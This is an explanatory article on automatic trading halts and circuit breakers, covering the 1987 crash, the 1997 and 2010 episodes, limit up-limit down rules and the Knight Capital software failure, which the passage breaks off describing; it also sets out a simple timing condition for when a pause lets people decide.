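# Circuit breakers and automatic pauses that return control of automated systems to people

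## What is an automatic pause, and when does it give people time to decide?

An automatic pause is a rule that stops or slows a fast system when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, so that people have time to understand what is happening and decide what to do. For example, if US share prices as a whole fall 7 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., trading automatically stops across the country's stock exchanges for 15 minutes. Traders can use that time to find out what is going on and rethink what they want to buy or sell before the market reopens.

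Exchanges call such a rule a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the current in an overloaded electrical circuit. Power stations, electricity grids, vehicles and computer services have rules that work on the same principle. (A different method, introduced in 2024 and also called "circuit breakers", acts on a language model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.)

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, made the stock market rule permanent in 2022. The rule's purpose is to let exchanges and traders "assess market conditions and systemic stress", according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). A pause gives people time but doesn't fix the problem itself, so its usefulness depends on whether it lasts long enough for the people who need it and whether the harm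 stops in the meantime.

### Some market vocabulary

An index is one number that tracks the prices of many shares. The US rule uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Traders use S&P 500 futures to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against its movements, without trading the shares themselves.

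An exchange keeps an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Market makers are firms that keep both kinds of offer on that list and earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices. Liquidity is how easily people can buy or sell something without moving its price much. The Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review by the economist Lucy Ackert, describes a market as deep when enough orders wait above and below the current price to absorb a large trade. If market makers withdraw their offers, the book thins out and an ordinary sale can push the price a long way.

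A margin call is a demand for cash from a trader whose position has lost value. The economist Laura Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that futures traders with losing positions have to pay according to each day's price change. Traders who cannot find the cash may have to sell. Their sales can push prices down again and set off further margin calls, in a loop that can run much faster than the traders can think.

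### The parts of a pause

The designers of a pause first choose what to measure. When the US exchanges reviewed their rule after using it four times in March 2020, they considered other indexes, S&P 500 futures and funds that track the S&P 500, but kept the S&P 500 index. The SEC accepted their reasoning that a temporary imbalance between buyers and sellers can move the price of a single traded product sharply, which could close the whole market by mistake. Using the index makes every exchange depend on one company's calculation. The company ran that calculation at three separate sites, but at the time a fully independent backup was only planned.

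The measurement and a threshold together form the trigger. The threshold should be high enough that ordinary bad days don't stop the system, but low enough that the pause doesn't come late. By the exchanges' count, the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962, so the rule can go years without stopping trading.

A pause also needs rules for what stops and what may continue. During a US trading halt no trades take place, but the New York Stock Exchange still accepts orders for the reopening and lets traders cancel or change existing orders, according to its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). It rejects orders that would have to execute immediately. Traders can therefore reconsider their orders before trading resumes. The halt also has to cover connected markets because, as Kodres points out, people who find one market closed will move to a connected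 one. Options exchanges halt along with the stock exchanges, and the futures exchange in Chicago has matching limits.

The halt lasts at least 15 minutes. On the four days in March 2020, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end and every other security within 30, so a few stayed shut for up to 45 minutes. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day.

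During a halt, traders decide what to do about their own orders. Officials confer on a conference call that links the stock and futures exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect margin. The SEC reports that on each of the four days, the call opened before the halt began and stayed open until every share was trading again. Opening it early was an advantage because the people who had to confer were already on the line. Clearing houses can also use the halt to check whether their members can still pay what they owe, and call for more margin if not. Kodres counts this among the better reasons for having halts.

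The last part of a pause is the restart, when US exchanges reopen each share with an auction that gathers the waiting orders and finds one price for them. On the main New York exchange, a designated market maker runs the auction by computer or, if conditions require it, by hand, in which case it may happen after the 15-minute mark. Two sister exchanges use only software. If the software finds no price within preset limits, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later, according to the NYSE. The restart time therefore depends on the waiting orders as well as the clock. Chicago's S&P 500 futures start trading five minutes before the halt ends, so stock traders can see a price before they commit to a trade.

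### Halts, slowdowns, kill switches and approvals

An automatic halt starts without human action and ends under a rule people wrote beforehand. Three other controls often have similar names but different functions.

A slowdown leaves the system running but caps its rate or delays each action. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. The delay is too short for a person to decide anything, but it protects customers from faster traders who know that a price on IEX is already out of date.

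A kill switch stops a system outright and has no set time for restarting it. A person usually operates it, so it depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to act. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although it worked. He died ten days later. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or a comparable procedure, but Perez objects that the law doesn't specify who may use it and on what evidence.

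Under a standing approval rule, a person must agree to each action before the system takes it, so no trigger is needed. However, the system can never run faster than its approver, which removes most of the reason for having a fast system. The rule is also a precaution taken in advance, so it does not stop anything already under way.

Real arrangements mix these types. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the rule for individual US stocks. Trades may continue within a moving price band, and trading halts for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

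### The time condition

Four lengths of time settle whether a pause can help:

- **H**, from the first sign of trouble until nobody can undo the harm
- **D**, the time to detect the trouble
- **S**, the time a stop takes to have its effect
- **U**, the time people need to understand, confer and decide

Without a pause, people can act in time only if D + U < H, where U includes the time needed to carry out their decision. With a pause, the stop must take effect before the harm is final (D + S < H), and the pause must last at least U. This assumes that the harm stops while the system is paused.

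An automatic pause gives people time to decide by stopping the system before it does irreversible damage. Suppose a runaway system will do such damage in 10 minutes, detecting the problem takes 1 minute, stopping the system is nearly instant, and the people responsible need 30 minutes to decide what to do. Without a pause, they decide at minute 31, which is 21 minutes too late. With an automatic pause, the system stops at minute 1, and a 30-minute pause gives them long enough to decide.

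A 15-minute pause would fail here, though less obviously. The system would restart at minute 16 with 9 of its original 10 minutes left, and the damage would be final at minute 25, six minutes before people reached a decision. In theory, a pause of just over 21 minutes would be enough, since people could keep deliberating after the restart. Requiring the full 30 minutes keeps the remaining 9 as a safety margin.

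Engineers have long used versions of this condition. In a chemical or gas plant, the counterpart of H is process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the engineering association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a conference presentation from Chevron Thailand (Soponpalarom, 2026), shows how to calculate it for a gas vessel whose inlet valve has stuck open, by dividing the amount of gas that separates the safe limit from the dangerous one by the fastest credible net inflow. For two example vessels, this simple calculation gave 5.5 and 4.6 seconds, and a more realistic simulation gave 15.3 and 6.0 seconds. A group of people cannot confer in 15 seconds, so D + U < H cannot be met and only an automatic stop can help. Even an automatic stop may be too slow. Soponpalarom found several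 cases in which the safeguard needed longer to respond than the process allowed, so D + S was greater than H.

S is not always zero, though it is easy to treat it that way. According to the SEC, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and funds in March 2020, but about 4,400 futures and options on futures still traded for a minute after the halts began, and the options exchanges had to cancel some 5,000 late trades. A one-minute delay does little damage when H is an hour, but it is longer than H itself when H is 30 seconds.

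U is the hardest of the four to know, and nuclear regulators require plants to measure it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2016 review plan asks any plant that relies on operators to act in an emergency to show that the time available exceeds the time required. The plant breaks the task into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and includes time for diagnosis, communication and travel. Crews then perform the task on a simulator in real time, and each crew's time plus a margin must be less than the time available. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible mistake. If the crews cannot meet this limit, the plant should consider automation.

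The margin matters because one successful rehearsal is weak evidence that crews will always finish in time. An earlier NRC report on how operators respond to fires, published in 2007, distinguishes feasible actions, which a crew can complete in time, from reliable ones, which different crews can complete repeatedly under varying conditions. Smoke, noise, stress and an initial mistake all lengthen U, and a demonstration may include none of them. The stock market's 15-minute pause rests on judgement rather than comparable evidence. The SEC considered that length appropriate for traders to assess the market, and it may well be enough, but the SEC cited no measurement of how long they need.

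### When harm continues during the pause

A pause may stop the visible activity while some of the damage continues. Suppose that harm builds at a steady rate and the pause only slows it. In the example above, the damage would become final 9 minutes after the pause begins if harm continued at full speed. At half speed it takes 18 minutes, so the damage is final at minute 19, while the system is still halted and the meeting is still going on. To give people their 30 minutes, the pause must cut the rate of harm by more than 70 percent, to less than 9/30 of its original level.

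| Case (H = 10, D = 1, S near 0, U = 30) | Harm is final at minute | People decide at minute | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10 | 31 | No |
| 15-minute pause, harm stops | 25 | 31 | No |
| 30-minute pause, harm stops | 40 | 31 | Yes |
| 30-minute pause, harm at half speed | 19 | 31 | No |
| 30-minute pause, harm at full speed | 10 | 31 | No |

The same calculation applies to slowdowns. A rate limit that made the whole runaway process at least three and a third times slower from minute 1 would give people the 30 minutes without halting anything. A fixed delay on each action is weaker, because the time it adds depends on how many actions must follow one another. At 350 microseconds per action, adding the missing 21 minutes would take 3.6 million successive actions.

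Harm can continue after an automated system stops. During a trading halt, clearing houses can still call for margin, and a trader who receives such a call must find the cash without being able to sell any shares. In industry, the stop itself can be dangerous. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore design for a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm.

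## Why did stock exchanges adopt automatic halts after the 1987 crash?

US exchanges adopted automatic halts because parts of the stock market had stopped working in October 1987 without any plan. Order systems jammed, exchanges closed at different times, and banks and traders did not know who could still pay. The officials who investigated concluded that a market falling that fast will halt somehow, so exchanges should design the halt in advance.

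On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 and 11.7 percent. These figures come from the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report after the task force's chairman, Nicholas Brady. President Reagan set up the task force in the week of the crash, and it had 60 days to work out what had happened. It reconstructed the crash largely from records of individual trades.

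### How the crash unfolded

Prices began to fall on the Wednesday before the crash, after the government announced a larger trade deficit than traders expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the Dow had lost about 10 percent. The task force believed this news had started an ordinary decline, and it put much of the blame for the collapse that followed on portfolio insurance.

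Portfolio insurance was a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market. As prices fell, the fund had to hold less in shares. Most portfolio insurers sold S&P 500 futures rather than the shares themselves. Selling futures was quicker and cheaper, and it offset the fund's losses in much the same way.

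Under a typical model, a 10 percent fall in the market meant selling more than 20 percent of the portfolio. Insurers were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion under similar rules, so a rule that may be reasonable for one fund made them all sell when prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which required more sales. By Friday's close the models required at least $12 billion of sales, and the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see these sales coming and sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply.

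The futures traded in Chicago and most of the shares in New York. When the futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures, sold the shares and kept the difference. This trading normally keeps the two prices close. On 19 October it also carried the portfolio insurers' selling from Chicago to New York.

Before trading opened that Monday, almost $500 million of sell orders had piled up in DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system. For up to an hour, many dealers could not open trading in the shares they were responsible for. The published indexes therefore still used Friday's prices for those shares, which made futures look far cheaper than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares to profit from the gap between futures and index prices, which was partly due to these outdated prices.

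After a late-morning rally, the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950 between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. By then DOT was so slow that arbitrageurs could not tell what price they would get, and many stopped trading. This briefly relieved the pressure on shares, but it also removed some of the main buyers of futures. Futures prices dropped well below share prices, and people who might have bought shares took this as a sign that share prices would fall further. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading.

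DOT received orders for 396 million shares that day. At times the mechanical printers on the trading floor could not keep up, so orders went through late, often at prices very different from those customers had seen when they decided to trade.

Meanwhile, traders had to pay for their losses. The clearing houses for futures and options required their members to deposit $3 billion on Monday, but didn't pay the money they collected during the day to the winners until Tuesday. A firm that had lost on options and gained as much on futures still had to find the cash. Banks did not know which firms had lost money, and some withdrew credit. Two large firms waited until after 3:00 p.m. on Tuesday for $1.5 billion that the futures clearing house owed them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) adds that the system for transferring money between banks also had delays and halts.

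False rumours that clearing houses had failed kept buyers away. At 8:15 on Tuesday morning, before the stock market opened, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with cash. The task force thought there had been a real possibility of far worse consequences without that promise.

### The unplanned halts of 20 October

The Dow rose by almost 200 points in the first hour of trading on Tuesday, then began to fall. S&P 500 futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was just above 1,700. The New York Stock Exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account, which removed most of the trading that normally kept the two prices close.

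Exchanges then began to close in response to one another. The options exchange in Chicago stopped trading at 11:45 a.m. because its rules required at least 80 percent of the shares in its index to be trading in New York. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted S&P 500 futures at 12:15 p.m., partly because of a rumour that the New York exchange was about to shut, which it never did.

The futures halt was improvised, but the Dow then rose 125 points in 45 minutes. With futures closed, most portfolio insurers could not sell, and there was no alarming futures price to deter share buyers. When futures reopened just after 1:00 p.m., the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Prices began a lasting recovery around 2:00 p.m., as large companies announced share buybacks.

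This fits the idea that a halt can interrupt a selling loop, and that the loop may restart if nobody has dealt with its cause. It is weak evidence for either, since it is a single episode on a day when much else was happening.

### What the task force expected from a halt

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms gave three reasons for having circuit breakers. One was to limit credit risk, because a "time-out" would let firms settle what they owed and make sure that everyone was solvent. Another was to let people evaluate prices calmly while exchanges publicised any excess of sell orders, to attract investors who buy when they judge shares to be cheap. These investors do not trade by formula and need time to gather information before they commit money, so in a fast crash the automatic sell orders arrive before they have decided whether to buy.

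The remaining reason was that circuit breakers could change how investors behaved long before any crash. Portfolio insurers had planned as if they could always sell enormous amounts quickly, which the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". A written rule that the market may close, even if it was never used, would make that illusion harder to keep up, so fewer investors would adopt strategies that depended on it.

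The argument about credit seems to be the weakest one for halting trading for an hour or two. A bank might have learned in an hour which of its customers were in trouble, but some of the payments that worried people on 20 October arrived many hours late.

The task force acknowledged that halts can trap investors and disrupt their efforts to protect themselves against losses. It answered that the market had stopped anyway in October, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This argument is persuasive when a market is close to breaking down, but it gives no reason to stop one that still works while prices fall.

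The proposal depended on coordinating halts in shares, futures and options. The task force regarded the three as one market, because the same firms traded all of them and prices in each affected the others. A halt in one could therefore make things worse in another, as the trouble with DOT had done in futures.

### A trigger that drifted

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets was made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators. In May 1988 it suggested halting all the markets for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. These were falls of about 12 and 20 percent at the time. In October the exchanges adopted the rule, alongside separate limits on program trading.

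Officials already knew that a tight trigger could do harm. In testimony that June, Gould (1988) warned that narrow limits that frequently shut the market would be self-defeating. The working group also expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12 and 20 percent, according to a later staff report from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998).

The exchanges renewed the rule every year but left the thresholds unchanged. As share prices rose, a 250-point fall became smaller in percentage terms, and by July 1996 it was only 4.5 percent. The regulators had been concerned since 1995 and twice urged the exchanges in 1996 to raise the thresholds. In early 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points, but this was too little. By October 1997 the first threshold would have had to be about 925 points to represent a 12 percent fall again.

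### 27 October 1997

The rule stopped trading for the first time on 27 October 1997, as investors worried about falling markets in Asia. According to the SEC staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point trigger at 1:59 p.m., then recovered about 70 points. It fell again and reached the trigger at 2:36 p.m., down 4.54 percent. The shares, options and index futures markets then halted for 30 minutes.

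Most trading firms waited, and a few checked on their orders. None reported having to fix a shortage of cash or capital. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:10 p.m. more than 82 percent of the S&P 500 shares on the New York exchange had reopened.

Prices then fell much faster. The Dow lost over 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30 p.m. This required a one-hour halt, which ended trading for the day because the market was due to close at 4:00 p.m. The SEC's staff thought fear of an early close may have sped up some of the selling, though they could not establish this from one event. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.2 percent. On Tuesday it dropped a further 2.6 percent by 10:06 a.m., then rallied to close 4.7 percent up.

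The staff concluded that the first threshold was much too low. The Dow had fallen by that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and every firm they interviewed said trading should not have stopped at that point. They described the first halt as harmless but of little use. The early close did clearer harm. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close an options position in time, and brokers were unsure what to do with customers' unfilled orders. On a day when many options expired, the losses could have been severe.

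The exchanges' computers had also improved since 1987. The New York exchange struggled to handle 604 million shares on the day of the crash, but on 28 October 1997 it traded over a billion with only minor delays. The trigger was therefore out of date, both because a given number of points was now a smaller percentage fall and because the market could cope with a larger one. Expressing the threshold as a percentage corrects only the first problem.

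The Chicago Fed article proposed measuring the strain more directly, by halting all the markets once a certain share of New York stocks had stopped trading. This trigger would adjust automatically as capacity grew. But it would take effect only after the breakdown had begun, which planned halts were supposed to avoid.

### The present rule

Regulators approved percentage thresholds in April 1998, and in 2012 they replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The table shows each version of the rule, with all falls measured from the previous day's close.

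| Approved | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 Dow points (about 12%) | 1 hour |
| | 400 Dow points (about 20%) | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 Dow points (by then 4.5%) | 30 minutes |
| | 400 Dow points (by then 7%) | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | 350 Dow points (4.5% that October) | 30 minutes |
| | 550 Dow points (7.1% that October) | 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10% of the Dow | 1 hour before 2:00 p.m., 30 minutes until 2:30 p.m., then none |
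| | 20% of the Dow | 2 hours before 1:00 p.m., 1 hour until 2:00 p.m., then rest of day |
| | 30% of the Dow | Rest of day |
| May 2012 | 7% or 13% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m., then none |
| | 20% of the S&P 500 | Rest of day |

Under the 1998 version, exchanges set the point values once a quarter. They now recalculate them every day, so the thresholds keep pace with share prices without anyone having to propose a change. From 3:25 p.m., only a fall of at least 20 percent halts trading, which lets the market close normally after a smaller one.

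Regulators lowered the first threshold from 10 to 7 percent after the flash crash of May 2010, when the market fell about 9 percent and rebounded without triggering a halt. In 1998 they had said that a 7 percent fall was no reason to close the market. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a 7 percent fall now pauses trading for 15 minutes and cannot end the day early. Under today's percentages and cut-off, the Dow's decline on 27 October 1997 would probably have caused no halt, because the fall at 2:36 p.m. was too small and the index seems to have passed 7 percent only after the 3:25 p.m. cut-off.

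Stock and futures exchanges took longer to coordinate their limits. In 1998, S&P 500 futures could fall no more than 20 percent in a day, while shares could fall 30 percent. According to the Chicago Fed article, a trader relying on futures to cover losses elsewhere might suddenly have to find cash for the difference. A smaller mismatch lasted until 2020, when an industry review of that March's halts recommended raising a 5 percent limit on futures to match the stock market's 7 percent limit.

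When the New York exchange first asked to make the rule permanent, the SEC questioned the lack of any continuing check on whether the design was still appropriate. Under the version approved in 2022, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls 5 percent, even if trading never stops. This second requirement covers the case where the threshold has become too high, the opposite of the problem in 1997, and so produces no halts to analyse.

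## What did the 2010 flash crash show about pauses at machine speed?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 suggests that a pause of a few seconds can interrupt a selling loop between computers, even though people can't decide anything in that time. Share-index futures stopped falling around the time of a five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange. The stock market had no matching pause, and hundreds of individual shares and funds kept collapsing for several minutes.

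### The afternoon of 6 May

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the main account of the crash in a joint report nearly five months later. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's findings at length and adds an analysis of the trading records. The report drew partly on an early version of that paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

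Markets were already unusually volatile that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (electronically traded S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further losses.

The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly it finished. Such a rule is meant to keep a big order from swamping the market, since it sells more only when others are trading more. But volume can rise without new buyers. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume rises from 50,000 to 100,000 a minute, the algorithm raises its sales from 4,500 to 9,000.

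High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought some of the contracts, then began to sell them on. In the 14 seconds before the pause they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. They could trade the company's 75,000 contracts among themselves but could not absorb them all.

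Meanwhile, buy orders were running out. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports investigators' finding that the full order book held orders to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Yet the number of orders close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between buying and selling prices remained small even as prices fell. A trigger based on either of those measures would have given little warning.

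The final drop took about half a second. The price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, on the sale of just 1,100 contracts, according to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Duffy chaired CME Group, which owns the Chicago futures exchange. Some of those sales came from stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25. That triggered another stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,056.

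The exchange had a safeguard called Stop Logic against such chains. If stop orders were about to move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points, the exchange's computer stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. This happened at 2:45:28 p.m. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but they couldn't enter new orders to trade at any available price. The market reopened with an auction at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

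### Why individual shares kept falling

Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the United States, were at one point down 23 percent on the day. A minute later they were down 36 percent, and in the next five minutes they rose by more than 25 percent. Berman estimates that $25 million of buying would have stopped the fall at 23 percent, a small sum for such a large market.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The trades involved over 300 shares and funds, some of which sold for a penny. Many market makers had to keep an offer to buy in the order book at all times, and did so with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. When the serious offers disappeared, customers' automatic sell orders went through at the stub quotes' prices. The exchanges later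 cancelled these trades, so people could still undo some of the damage.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because, as Duffy points out, by that time of day it required a fall of 20 percent.

Trading firms, however, had their own pauses. Market makers and other traders told SEC staff that they had withdrawn because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their own limits on losses, positions and system capacity. Many could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. They could not trade on wrong prices, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were right. Each firm's decision to stop was reasonable, but the firms stopped at different times and in different ways, so sell orders kept arriving after many of the buyers had left.

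Exchanges also acted separately. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too far, while others continued trading normally. Duffy argued that this made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. The traders whom the SEC interviewed disagreed, saying that the slowdowns worried them as a sign of market volatility but did not stop them from trading elsewhere.

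### The dispute over the cause

The joint report gave the mutual fund company's order a leading role in the crash. The exchange's owner objected that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the order was being filled. The timing also counts against the regulators' account, because the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low and 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising. Selling at that faster pace was evidently not enough by itself to push prices down.

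Berman, who worked on the investigation, replied that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. Accounts also differ on how the algorithm traded. The data firm Nanex argued that it only placed orders and waited for buyers, but a later academic study found that half of its orders sold immediately at the best available price.

Others blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. This counts against the idea that they started the crash, though a pattern that is harmless in a calm market may still worsen a fall. In the stock market, high-frequency traders moved from roughly balanced trading to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45.

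In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which meant placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel so that more people seemed to want to sell than really did. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. But by the authorities' own account, he had switched off his spoofing program about five minutes before prices reached their low. The program may have helped to thin out the market, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the crash.

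These explanations are compatible. The market had lost most of its buyers by 2:40, so an order it would have absorbed in the morning could do great damage. It matters for the design of a pause that officials with legal powers and months of work could not settle the question, because nobody could have settled it during the crash either.

### What five seconds can do

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with starting the recovery by letting traders supply "much needed liquidity". CME Group owns the exchange, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The crash is also a single event with no comparison, and Duffy's own sequence of trades seems to show buyers returning at 1,056 just before the pause began, so prices might have recovered without it.

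The pause still probably deserves some of the credit. Futures stopped falling within a second or so of its start, and they recovered even though the company's algorithm was selling faster than before. The pause plausibly helped by interrupting a chain of stop orders. In continuous trading, each stop order executes against whatever offers to buy are there at that instant, and the resulting price triggers the next stop order. The pause gave firms' computers time to send new offers to buy, and the auction matched all the waiting orders at one price instead of letting each sale push the price lower.

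None of this returned control to people. In terms of the time condition, detecting the problem and stopping the market (D + S) took a fraction of a second, fast enough to interrupt the chain. People needed far longer than the five-second pause to understand and decide (U). Traders spent minutes wondering whether their data was correct, and Berman says the SEC took three months to assemble the records for the stock market. People had made the important decisions long before, when they chose a threshold of 6 points and a pause of five seconds.

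A five-second pause can therefore help when the trouble comes from how automated orders interact and willing buyers need only a moment to respond. If prices are falling because of bad news or the failure of a large firm, the same orders are likely to return when the pause ends.

The Chicago futures exchange still uses very short pauses. Under a rule called Velocity Logic, it stops trading in a future for a few seconds if the price moves too far too fast. Trading in linked options also stops, and resumes a few seconds after the future reopens, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*. The broker Interactive Brokers recorded several of these pauses in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, set off by news that the US government was suspending new tariffs. Traders were responding to real news, not a malfunction, and the pauses only split the price move into stages.

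### Limit up-limit down

Within months of the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any large company's stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes. The rule's weakness was that trading stopped only after someone had traded at an extreme price. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, called limit up-limit down, that prevents such trades. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, and later made it permanent.

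The rule works in five steps:

1. **Reference price.** A central computer calculates the average price of a share's trades over the past five minutes. It replaces the old reference price only if the new average differs by at least 1 percent, and no more often than every 30 seconds.
2. **Price band.** Nobody may trade the share more than a set percentage above or below the reference price. The band is 5 percent for shares of large companies priced above $3 and 10 percent for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.
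3. **Limit state.** If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest offer to buy rises to the top, a 15-second clock starts. Trading may continue at or inside the edge. If traders fill or cancel all the orders waiting at the edge in that time, normal trading resumes.
4. **Trading pause.** If they don't, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it everywhere for five minutes.
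5. **Reopening auction.** The listing exchange restarts trading with an auction, as it does after a market-wide halt. The auction price becomes the new reference price.

Suppose a large company's share has been trading at $50, and someone enters a very large sell order.

| Time | Event | Permitted prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 p.m. | The five-minute average is $50 | $47.50 to $52.50 |
| 2:00:10 | The sell order uses up all offers to buy above $47.50, and the rest of it waits at $47.50 | $47.50 to $52.50 |
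| 2:00:25 | Some of those shares are still unsold, so a pause begins | None |
| 2:05:25 | The auction finds a price of $46 | $43.70 to $48.30 |

If buyers had taken all the shares on offer at $47.50 by 2:00:24, there would have been no pause. The 15-second wait therefore separates a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in what people will pay. According to the SEC's notice of a 2026 amendment, the pause exists for the second case, to "accommodate more fundamental price moves". Without it, the band could hold a share at a price that nobody thought was right.

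Because the reference price follows the market, the rule reacts to how quickly a share falls rather than how far. If the share falls steadily and trades are evenly spread, the five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind the current price. For the price to be 5 percent below that average, it must fall by roughly 2 percent a minute. A share losing 1 percent a minute could drop by about 26 percent in half an hour without reaching the edge of its band. The market-wide rule covers some of these cases, but only when the whole index falls.

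People have more of a role here than in Chicago's five-second pause. If the best offer to buy has fallen below the band while sellers hold out for a higher price, trading can dry up without any limit state, and the listing exchange may then decide to call a pause. Five minutes also gives a trader time to check for news about one company, but it is much less useful when hundreds of stocks pause at once, as on 24 August 2015. The LULD Plan's committee found no need to adjust the bands after reviewing trading in 2025.

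### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software fault. Its computers traded by mistake for about 45 minutes because the firm had no adequate way to stop them automatically. These findings come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

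Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician installed the code on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders with no way to detect when a customer's order was complete.

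The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered no automatic response. The monitoring program raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

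Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

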